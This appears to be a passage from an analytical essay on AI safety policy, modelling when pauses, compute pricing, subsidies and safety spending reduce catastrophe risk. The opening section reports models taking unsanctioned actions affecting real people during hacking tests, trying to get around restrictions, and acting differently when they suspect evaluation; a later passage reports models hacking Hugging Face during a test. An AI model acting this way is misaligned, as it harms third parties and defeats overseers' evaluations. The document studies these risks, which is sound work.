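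The rates also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) when the UK's AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills with internet access. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, a rate it describes as comparable to that of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore has rates of 39%, 21% and roughly 0.01%, depending on what it was doing and what counted as misbehaviour.

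Comparing different models doesn't show a consistent trend with capability either. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models, but Opus 5 better aligned than Mythos 5.

These rates are even harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during its behavioural audit and found signs in 43% of transcripts that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model might behave better because it thinks it is being watched, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

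As a rough calculation, suppose Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspected one in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, its overall rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 5.4% in the others, still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If it suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios, the same overall rate would mean misbehaviour in 78% of the others. This is an extreme case, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it, and neither the 43% nor the 96% comes from the sandbox scenarios. Anthropic could narrow the range by running the same scenarios with and without the clues that make the model suspicious.

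## When does slowing capability or raising the price of compute reduce risk?

When safety work can't keep up with capability, people can also hold capability back, but whether this reduces risk depends on what happens to safety work at the same time. Safety is adequate when S/C^κ exceeds the difficulty, D. Halving capability effort while leaving safety effort alone multiplies S/C^κ by 2^κ. Halving both multiplies it by 2^(κ − 1), which is an improvement only when κ is above 1. Building the same system later leaves C unchanged, so the benefit comes entirely from the safety work done in the meantime.

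The table shows how each policy changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe. It assumes that D is log-uniform over four orders of magnitude, so each doubling of S/C^κ adds 7.5 percentage points to that chance. In the last column, total safety effort quadruples during a one-year delay.

| κ | Half the capability effort | Half of both efforts | Same capability, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | −7.5 points | +15 points |
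| 0.5 | +3.8 | −3.8 | +15 |
| 1 | +7.5 | No change | +15 |
| 2 | +15 | +7.5 | +15 |

κ also determines how fast capability can safely grow. If safety effort doubles every six months, capability effort can double every three months when κ = 0.5 without safety falling behind, but only once a year when κ = 2.

### Dearer compute

A higher price for computing power tends to reduce both kinds of effort. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that race to develop an AI system, each buying compute and dividing it between performance and safety. A company's performance is

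p = B × Xp^β

and its safety is

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Xp and Xs are the compute it uses for performance and for safety, and A and B are constants. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. s is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster, so s = 3 means a 75% chance. Putting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ)

To keep s constant, Xs^α has to grow in proportion to Xp^(θβ). Xs must therefore grow as Xp^(θβ/α), and

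κ = θβ/α

In the model, better performance raises a company's chance of winning the race, while a disaster hurts every company. In every case Jensen and colleagues computed with identical companies, raising the price of compute made a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β, or equivalently κ > 1. They did not prove this result.

Suppose α = β = 0.5, so that safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute and κ equals θ. Suppose s starts at 3 and a price rise makes every company halve the compute it buys for both safety and performance. If θ = 2, s rises to 4.2 and each company's chance of avoiding disaster rises from 75% to 81%. If θ = 1, neither changes. If θ = 0.5, s falls to 2.5 and the chance falls to 72%. Companies in the model also adjust how they divide their compute, which alters the size of these changes but not their direction.

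The exponents below 1 in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, if taken at face value, imply that more expensive compute would make competitors less safe. But they come from a few kinds of fault in fairly small models, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The model by Jensen and colleagues also leaves out time, because companies in it choose only once. More expensive compute could reduce risk even with κ below 1 if it delays dangerous systems and some safety research needs few chips.

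A government or cloud provider could instead charge companies different prices. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one company can bring the probability of a disaster as close to zero as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can have the opposite effect, because the company uses the cheap compute to race. The result for large subsidies assumes that companies care about performance only as a way to win.

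Which company should get a modest subsidy depends on θ. When θ is fairly high, it is better to subsidize the company that is already better at turning compute into performance, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure to neglect safety. When θ is higher still, no subsidy is best. When θ is low and any company could cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the weaker company, because a wide gap would push it to neglect safety.

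Helping the more cautious company reduces risk if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other company thinks safety is trivially easy, but it can increase risk if they disagree less about how hard safety is. When companies differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one with less to lose. The company with more to lose will keep up its safety spending anyway, whereas the one with less to lose would cut its own if its rival became stronger.

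### Would companies slow down by themselves?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government making them. In their model, each company can develop at any speed up to a maximum, and a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed below that maximum, whatever the companies do. There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once that company is above it, both companies face a hazard that can rise with its distance from the threshold.

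A pause therefore doesn't remove the risk from systems that are already above the threshold. Suppose the threshold rises half as fast as capability does at full speed, and each month of full-speed progress above the threshold adds 0.5% a month to the hazard rate. Companies that start at the threshold and race for a year end up six months of progress above it, with a hazard rate of 3% a month. If they then pause, the threshold takes another year to catch up, and the chance of catastrophe in that year is 16%, the same as in the year of racing. In a second year of racing, the chance would have been 42%, so the pause is still well worth it.

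Whether the companies would choose to hold back depends on how the hazard compares with the profits from racing. Let g be the threshold's speed as a fraction of the maximum. Let a be the rate at which full-speed progress raises a company's own profits, and b the rate at which it lowers its rival's. If the hazard rate is the same at every point above the threshold, the behaviour changes at two values:

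(1 − g) × (a − b) and (1 − g) × a

For example, if a is 20% a year, b is 10% and g is one half, the two thresholds are 5% and 10% a year. With a hazard rate below 5%, the companies race, and no lasting restraint is stable. Above 10%, holding back is stable and all-out racing isn't. Between the two, either can happen. Both companies would do better by holding back, but neither can bring that about alone, because a company that slows down while its rival always races only loses its lead.

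The companies in this model count only their own lost profits. At a hazard rate of 4% a year, they would race even though the chance of catastrophe within a decade would be about one in three.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because companies that stay at the threshold give up less growth. If the threshold rises at 80% of the maximum speed instead of half, the two values fall to 2% and 4% a year. But if safety effort accumulates at a steady rate and κ = 2, doubling the capability that is safe takes four times the total effort. The threshold therefore rises more slowly over time, and restraint that was once in the companies' interest might stop being so. Fudenberg and Koh also find that if companies wait until capability is far enough above the threshold, they prefer to keep racing, because a pause would give up too much growth and leave them exposed for too long.

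Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If a company releases its systems a year after building them, and its rival sees only the released systems, the company can race for a year before the rival notices. With g at one half, that gives it a lead of six months of full-speed progress. When the hazard is in the middle range, restraint may last only if the delay is short enough. Evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

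### More time for research, more time exposed

Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises on its own schedule. Gan makes protection depend on research, with the hazard rate equal to

(h + k × v) × e^(−K)

K is the stock of safety knowledge (Gan writes S), and v is the speed of progress. The state risk of the current system is h, and the transition risk of moving to a stronger one is k × v. Both h and k depend on capability, and knowledge reduces both risks in the same proportion. Slowing down gives knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also exposes people to existing systems for longer.

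To estimate how much a month of safety research adds to K, Gan uses judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026. It estimates that going at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan's own assumption is that this cap is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of the period, during which safety research continues and total compute stays fixed.

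A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40% chance to 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018, because the system that exists at the start is slightly dangerous. The hazard after the pause must therefore fall from 1.386 to 0.493, which is 36% of its original value. To achieve this in 12 months, each month of safety research must cut all later hazard by 8.3%.

The table applies the same equation to other pauses and other levels of research productivity. In every case, the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75%.

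| Pause at the start | Research removes 8.3% of later hazard a month | Research is a quarter as productive | Research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 40% | 67% | 76% |
| 24 months | 18% | 58% | 76% |
| 60 months | 3% | 37% | 78% |

Even an endless pause would leave a risk of 2.7% in the first case and 10% in the second, because the existing system stays dangerous until research makes it safe. In the third case, an endless pause would make catastrophe certain.

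A short pause reduces risk if

m × H > w

where m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes, H is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the current monthly hazard from existing systems. At the start of Gan's scenario, H is 1.386 and w is only 0.00235, so a pause helps as long as research removes more than 0.17% of later hazard a month. The bar is so low because danger rises steeply with capability, with three quarters of it in the last three months. If the same total danger were spread evenly over the 18 months and all came from existing systems, research would have to remove more than 5% a month. A requirement that rises steeply with capability therefore favours slowing down early, while most of the danger is still ahead.

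The same inequality implies that late in the scenario, after month 15.9, a pause raises the risk if safety research stays at its usual level, because existing systems are by then very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

Slowing down can also increase risk if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a limit on capability research that stretches the 18 months to 30. With no gain in safety knowledge, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to do their research with 21-month-old AI models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous.

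A 12-month pause at the start is an exception. If compute keeps growing during the pause, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the lab resumes with more compute and spends less time at the dangerous levels. This assumes that transition risk rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, the rush after the pause could make things worse, which is the usual worry about a compute overhang.

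### Promising a limit on risk and a limit on delay

A government might want to cap monthly risk and also promise that domestic companies won't fall behind a rival country. Gan shows that the government can't guarantee both without knowing something about how productive safety research is. In the scenario, the cap is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk from the final system would be 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap takes 17.2 months of research even if all compute goes to safety.

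If the rival's position allows 12 months of delay, the lab has 30 months in total. No policy can keep both promises in that time unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as in the calibration. Gan finds a policy that works from 69% upwards. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then develops at its original pace and uses the remaining compute for safety. At 69%, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe.

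An ordinary limit on compute shares instead fixes when each level of capability arrives, however productive safety research is, and leaves the risk uncertain. Choosing between the two kinds of rule partly means choosing whether capability should be delayed or risk should rise if safety research goes worse than expected.

### Slowing down alone

Gan (2026) applies the same hazard equation to three competing labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. When the labs race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three follow the rule that would maximise their joint value, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one lab adopts the slow pace, the others slow down only partly and the chance is still 57%.

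More safety work lowers risk less than it seems to, because labs respond by racing harder. If every lab must raise safety from 5% to 25% of its compute, racing labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. If the labs also follow a common rule on speed, the chance is 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which covers monitoring and audits but not speed, to lower risk without slowing the race. The accord also has no penalties.

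These results depend on racing carrying a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller reduction in percentage points. In this model, even labs that could coordinate perfectly would have no reason to slow down if safety research added nothing to knowledge.

A rival country limits how long the leader can pause alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. A 12-month pause lowers this to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both do. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer without the leader being overtaken, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%.

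All these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first of them finishes. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country itself finishes, the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. Pausing would then achieve very little unless the follower's systems also became safer.

A domestic rule can raise global risk. If the follower races, a risk cap on the leader lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's systems alone from 75% to 65%, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most at high capability, which lets a less careful follower catch up just where systems are most dangerous.

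A joint pause also becomes harder to enforce as compute grows. A secret programme that would take 12 months to catch up at the start would take only 5.7 months after two years. In the main example, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8.

### The 2026 debate over pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The letter, which Reece (2026) quotes, argues that society "may need the option to buy time". The AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean controlling when a country, or the world, develops AI above a given level of capability. It put forward four options:

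- a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, with all compute serving customers
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
- a rule that companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old
- a cap on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example 1% a month

These options add different amounts of safety research during the delay. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows about four times as fast when a pause moves research compute to safety as when it gives all of that compute to customers.

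Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed pacing in September, and the heads of several other AI companies soon supported it too. Amodei argues that slower progress could give safety work another year or two, and that today's models make this work far more productive than it was a few years ago. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and is less optimistic about how much a year would help. The first two columns of results in the table of pauses illustrate this difference. If research removes 8.3% of later hazard a month, a two-year pause reduces the risk from 75% to 18%. If research is a quarter as productive, even a five-year pause doesn't reduce the risk to 18%.

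The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the amount of time matters even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work. AI systems could make safety research more productive. In Gan's inequality, this would raise m and make a month of delay more valuable, as long as much of the danger is still ahead.

Some critics doubt that safety requires slowing down. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for policies that reduce risk without much effect on innovation, and for building up the government's ability to regulate in case regulation becomes necessary. These measures would be enough if safety effort could grow as fast as the requirement. With κ = 2 and capability effort doubling every six months, safety effort would have to double every three months. Waiting to regulate also assumes that the need will become clear in time, which is doubtful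 if the requirement jumps.

*Radical Optionality* also warns that strict rules could drive development to places with less oversight. The risk cap in *Agreements Have a Clock* similarly helps a less careful follower. People who share this worry can still support preparing for a joint slowdown. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

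Other critics, among them Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the most reliable way to prevent a disaster is to make one company so dominant that nobody can compete with it. This suggests that the critics' objection and the case for safety can both be right. The model leaves out what customers or the public would lose from that dominance.

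People also disagree about how dangerous current systems are. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after its models hacked Hugging Face during a test. Such incidents have alarmed many people and made them more interested in slowing down. But if existing systems are more dangerous than people thought, a pause also leaves more risk in place. If the starting system in Gan's scenario were ten times as dangerous and nothing else changed, the 12-month pause would leave a 49% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%. Even an endless pause would leave a 24% chance, so companies would also have to contain or withdraw the systems they already have.

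## Should safety money and research come early or late?

A pause gives people more time for safety work, but they still have to choose when to do that work. The best time depends partly on when safety effort is closest to falling short.

Suppose safety effort grows at a continuous rate gS and capability effort at a rate gC. Then C^κ grows at κ × gC, and the adjusted effort S/C^κ grows at

gS − κ × gC

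Adjusted effort, S/C^κ, has to stay above the difficulty D for as long as dangerous systems exist, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe depends on its lowest value during that period. If gS exceeds κ × gC, adjusted effort rises over time and is lowest when systems first become dangerous. If gS is smaller than κ × gC, adjusted effort falls and is lowest at the end of the dangerous period.

For example, suppose safety effort triples every year while capability effort quadruples. Suppose also that the dangerous period lasts four years, that safety effort has a 50% chance of being sufficient at the start, and that D is again log-uniform over four orders of magnitude.

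| κ | S/C^κ each year | Chance that effort is sufficient at the start | After four years | Throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises by half | 50% | 68% | 50% |
| 1 | Falls by a quarter | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

With κ = 0.5, only work done before the four-year dangerous period affects the outcome, but with κ = 1, work done during that period also counts because the hardest test comes last. The dividing line at these growth rates is κ = ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.79. With a fixed threshold, only work done before the dangerous period matters, provided that safety effort grows at all.

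Automation could move the line. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, partly because capability research depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week's thought. If effective capability effort grew at ten times its old rate while safety effort grew as before, the line would drop from 0.79 to 0.079, and safety work would fall behind almost any growing requirement. Adjusted effort would start to rise again once safety research caught up, so it would be lowest between the two speedups.

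If the safety tax rises and then falls, the tightest moment also comes in the middle, though not necessarily at the tax's peak. In the earlier example, the tax peaked at 100% when C was 10,000 and had halved by C = 100,000, so the required safety effort still grew fivefold over that range. If actual safety effort grows only 3.2-fold for every tenfold rise in capability effort, it falls further behind the requirement until C reaches 100,000. Cotton-Barratt expects the peak at mild to moderate superintelligence and wants more work aimed at that period, including political groundwork for a high tax. But earlier systems still need safety work, since nobody can go back and do it later.

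### Moving targets and ageing work

S is a running total of safety work, so a researcher-year from a decade ago adds as much to it as one from last week, unless the older work has become less useful. This is true even when the requirement grows, though past work then covers a smaller share of it and can seem to have lost value.

Suppose a field has done 1,000 units of work, exactly what current systems require. If the requirement doubles over the next few years, or if half of the old work becomes irrelevant, the field will have half of what it needs. In the first case, a unit of work done today still counts in full, so the rising requirement gives no reason to delay research. In the second case, depreciation does give a reason to delay, because a unit done at the end of that period would count twice as much as one done today.

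A growing safety requirement and the declining value of old research are also easy to confuse in measurements. Suppose the fresh research required grows as C^κ, where C is capability, and each unit of work done at capability C₀ counts for only (C₀/C)^δ of a unit at capability C. Someone who measured how much of the old work each new generation of models would need would find that the amount grew as C^(κ + δ). If κ and δ were both 0.5, the requirement would look proportional to capability, although the fresh research required would grow only as the square root of capability.

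Estimates of how quickly research loses value vary widely. At the 3% a year in Cook and Corlouer's model, ten-year-old research retains 74% of its original value. At 12%, the most pessimistic rate Cook calculated for research on language models, it retains 30%.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord calls a similar loss nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade on AI safety and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that others would have done the work anyway. The risk of such mistakes lowers the expected value of early research, just as depreciation does. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But the median respondent in a survey at the time gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and a shorter wait leaves less time for plans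 to go wrong.

Funders have further reasons to wait, since they can invest their money in the meantime and AI may make research much cheaper. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the claim that people will do most of the relevant safety work at "crunch time", with AI's help, so today's work adds little. Whether that follows depends on how AI and human research combine. Suppose people do 1,000 units of work and AI brings the total to 100,000. One more human unit raises the total by one if AI adds 99,000 units of its own, but by 100 if AI makes every human unit a hundred times as productive.

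Funders also can't wait indefinitely, because money left unspent when the danger arrives achieves nothing. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best strategy is to spend faster than funders did at the time.

### AI that comes soon and AI that comes later

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt compares safety work for two possible futures, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015 and one in which it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. Eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the first of four ratios between the two futures, and five estimated each of the others.

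| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early AI, relative to late AI | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to early AI, relative to late AI | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work done by the time it is needed, late AI relative to early AI | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far, late AI relative to early AI | 3 | 1–10 |

The first model measures the direct value of research and assumes that today's work doesn't change how much others do. Returns are again logarithmic, so the relative value of work on early AI is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Early AI is less likely, but far fewer people will have had time to prepare for it.

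The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in the total done so far remains a 1% increase until the AI arrives. Under logarithmic returns, that increase is worth the same whenever the AI arrives. One unit of work is a larger percentage of a smaller existing field, so the value of work on early AI relative to late AI is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable.

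Cotton-Barratt made the two models err in opposite directions and concluded that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude. The estimates don't support much more than that, since the first model's result ranges from 0.12 to 153 depending on whether every ratio is set to its lowest or highest estimate. The probability estimates also date from 2015. Someone who now considers the two periods equally likely, but keeps the other estimates, would get 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, so both would favour early AI.

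The first model assumes a fixed requirement because it makes the value of a unit of work depend only on the total work done. It therefore treats early and late AI as equally difficult to make safe, even though late AI may result from much more capability effort. As before, this doesn't matter under a log-uniform distribution, but it does under a bell curve.

The table uses the earlier bell curve, with a median difficulty of 100 and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. It sets C to 1 for early AI and 10 for late AI, and keeps Cotton-Barratt's medians for the other ratios.

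| Total work, early and late AI | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 300 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| 300 and 3,000 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 and 30,000 | 24 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Direct work on early AI comes out ahead in every case, so the direction of the first result doesn't depend on a fixed requirement here, but the size of the advantage does. If the field is large and the requirement is fixed, late AI will probably have received more than enough work. If κ = 2, late AI will still need much of that work, and the advantage nearly disappears.

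The growth model's result is less stable. With the totals in the last row, it rises from 0.66 to 4.8 under a fixed threshold, so a 1% larger field is worth almost five times as much for early AI as for late AI. If κ = 2, the result falls to 0.25, and the larger field is worth four times as much for late AI.

### Research now, money later?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if a given future happens, however likely that future is. It concludes that, for preventing an AI takeover, direct work probably has the most leverage if full automation is a little over two years away, and funding if it is closer to ten. Work on making the future better in other ways probably has the most leverage if full automation is more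 than ten years away. Forethought describes this as a rough research note and isn't very confident in it.

Forethought estimates that if people avoided a takeover, the future would be 30 to 50% more valuable with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date, when faster progress would make it easier for a few people to seize power. It would be 55 to 90% more valuable than with the 2045 date, when authoritarian countries would probably have more influence. So a researcher who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

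With logarithmic returns, a researcher can meet that condition fairly easily. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, at 10 to 25% a year. If total safety effort grew at that rate, it would be 2.1 to 6 times as large after eight years, so a researcher-year would be worth between a half and a sixth as much. But if a donor's investments grow as fast as the field, the donation is the same percentage of the total in 2035 as in 2027, and the greater value of the 2035 future favours waiting.

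Forethought adds that new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars by 2027, whereas a slower transition might let funders hire large numbers of AI researchers. Some projects need years to build up, so funders shouldn't necessarily hold money meant for 2035 until then.

The note also predicts that takeover risk will be lower if AI takes longer, because the field will have more resources and knowledge. This holds if safety effort grows faster than the requirement in the meantime, and may fail if κ is high. Forethought acknowledges one reason for doubt, that today's models may be unusually safe because they learn from human writing. If a later kind of AI didn't learn this way, the requirement could jump and much of the earlier research could lose its value.

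### Safety compute within a takeoff

A lab also has to decide when to use its computing power for safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan finds that safety's share should start high and fall relative to the share that serves customers. The scenario is again an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Customers may give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. The table keeps capability research at half of all compute.

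| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for about the first 12 months, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in stages to 5% | 51% |

The extra safety compute in each of the last three rows takes about the same total value from customers, so the fall from 58% to 51% is entirely due to timing. Knowledge gained earlier reduces more of the danger, because more of it is still ahead. Early compute is also worth less to customers, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models at that point.

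The second effect is larger here. At full speed, capability reaches the halfway point around month 15. Three quarters of the danger is still to come, so safety knowledge gained then protects against three quarters as much danger as knowledge gained at the start. But by then the lab has almost six times as much compute and its models are about three times as good, so customers lose about four times as much as they would have at the start when the lab takes one percentage point of compute from them.

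This comparison assumes that safety researchers learn as much from one percentage point of compute early on as they do later. If part of their learning instead grew with the square root of the compute they used, the growth in compute would no longer favour early work, but better models and the shrinking danger ahead still would.

In this scenario, nearly all the extra safety compute should come from customers' share if customers can use whatever compute the lab frees after the takeoff. Letting the lab cut capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by only another 0.002 percentage points. If customers can't use more than their original 45% of compute, letting the lab cut capability research lowers the chance by 0.9 points.

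The answer changes once customers have lost 30% of the takeoff's services. Each further cut then harms them so much that it is better to take compute from capability research, even if customers could use all the freed compute later. The cuts to research should come mostly at the start, when they delay every later danger and existing systems are still fairly safe.

Capability research should also give up compute for safety if it uses more than 64% of the lab's compute, because slowing it slightly then causes little delay. Gan concludes that this applies to Anthropic, because paying customers account for so little of its compute spending. But the rest of that spending includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

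Gan also considers safety knowledge that loses value as models improve, so that what researchers know at the start is half as protective by the end. This raises the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 87%. Devoting a constant 14.5% of compute to safety lowers that chance to 77%, compared with 58% when knowledge keeps its value. This is a 29% reduction in cumulative hazard instead of 37%.

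Depreciation weakens the case for early safety compute, because later knowledge has less time to become outdated before people need it. In Gan's formula, safety's share of compute can rise relative to customers' share only if knowledge gained at the start of the takeoff loses more than 68% of its protective effect by the end, or if safety research becomes much more productive during the takeoff. Even then, safety's relative share may not rise, because the remaining danger still shrinks as the takeoff proceeds.

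### Theory, current models and new researchers

General theory may take longer to produce useful results than research on current models, but it may remain useful for longer. Suppose a dollar buys one unit of useful work on current models or half a unit of theory. If the work on current models loses 30% of its value each year and the theory loses 3%, the two are worth the same after about two years.

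The form of the requirement affects this choice because it changes when the tightest moment comes. Suppose the four dangerous years in the first example begin a year from now. With κ = 0.5, the tightest moment is one year away, and work on current models is worth more than theory. With κ = 1, it is five years away, and theory is worth 2.6 times as much as work on current models.

The value of training researchers depends even more on the date of the tightest moment. Suppose an experienced researcher can either do one unit of research this year or train someone who starts work in two years and would not otherwise have joined the field. If the tightest moment is a year away, training achieves nothing. If it is five years away, the new researcher will have done three units. With depreciation of 20% a year, those three units will be worth 2.4 by then, while the experienced researcher's one early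 unit will be worth 0.41, so the advantage of training rises from threefold to about sixfold. Depreciation is therefore a reason to train people now and delay direct research.

| Form | Tightest moment | Theory or current models | Training or direct research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | When systems first become dangerous | Whichever can be ready by then | Direct research, unless the danger is years away |
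| Proportional | Early if safety effort grows faster than capability effort, otherwise late | Current models if it is early and near, theory if it is late | Direct research if it is near, training if it is late |
| Faster than capability | Usually late | Theory, if it holds for much stronger systems | Training, if it raises the growth rate of safety effort |
| Step | Often just after a jump | Theory that survives the jump, or study of the abilities behind it | Training in skills that people can use on the new problem |

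If the requirement grows fast enough, neither theory nor training may be enough. With κ = 2 and the growth rates in the first example, adjusted effort falls about 800-fold in four years. One more researcher would hardly change that, so people would have to slow capability growth or greatly speed up safety research. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* similarly argues that using AI to accelerate long-term research doesn't help if the dangerous AI is still finished first.

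Theory can also need an early start because some steps can't begin until earlier ones are finished, which Ord compares to building the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure of this consideration, since examples from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years. Training people and building up a field are safer early investments because people can change topics when they learn more. These investments work less well once the field has recruited the people who are easiest to interest, and growing too fast can dilute its values.

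Nobody knows the arrival date, so a field can divide its work among several possible dates. Ord recommends considering this kind of portfolio in *Broad Timelines*. A commenter in the forum discussion *broad timelines* expects work aimed at an early date to remain fairly useful if AI comes later, and work aimed at a late date to be less useful if AI comes early. *Timelines to what?* adds that researchers preparing for a distant date have to speculate about what the AI will be like, whereas a master's degree stays useful if AI takes longer than expected. In the example of theory and current models, though, the early-date work keeps only 17% of its value after five years. Whether early-date work transfers well therefore depends on how quickly it goes out of date, which nobody has measured across several generations of models.
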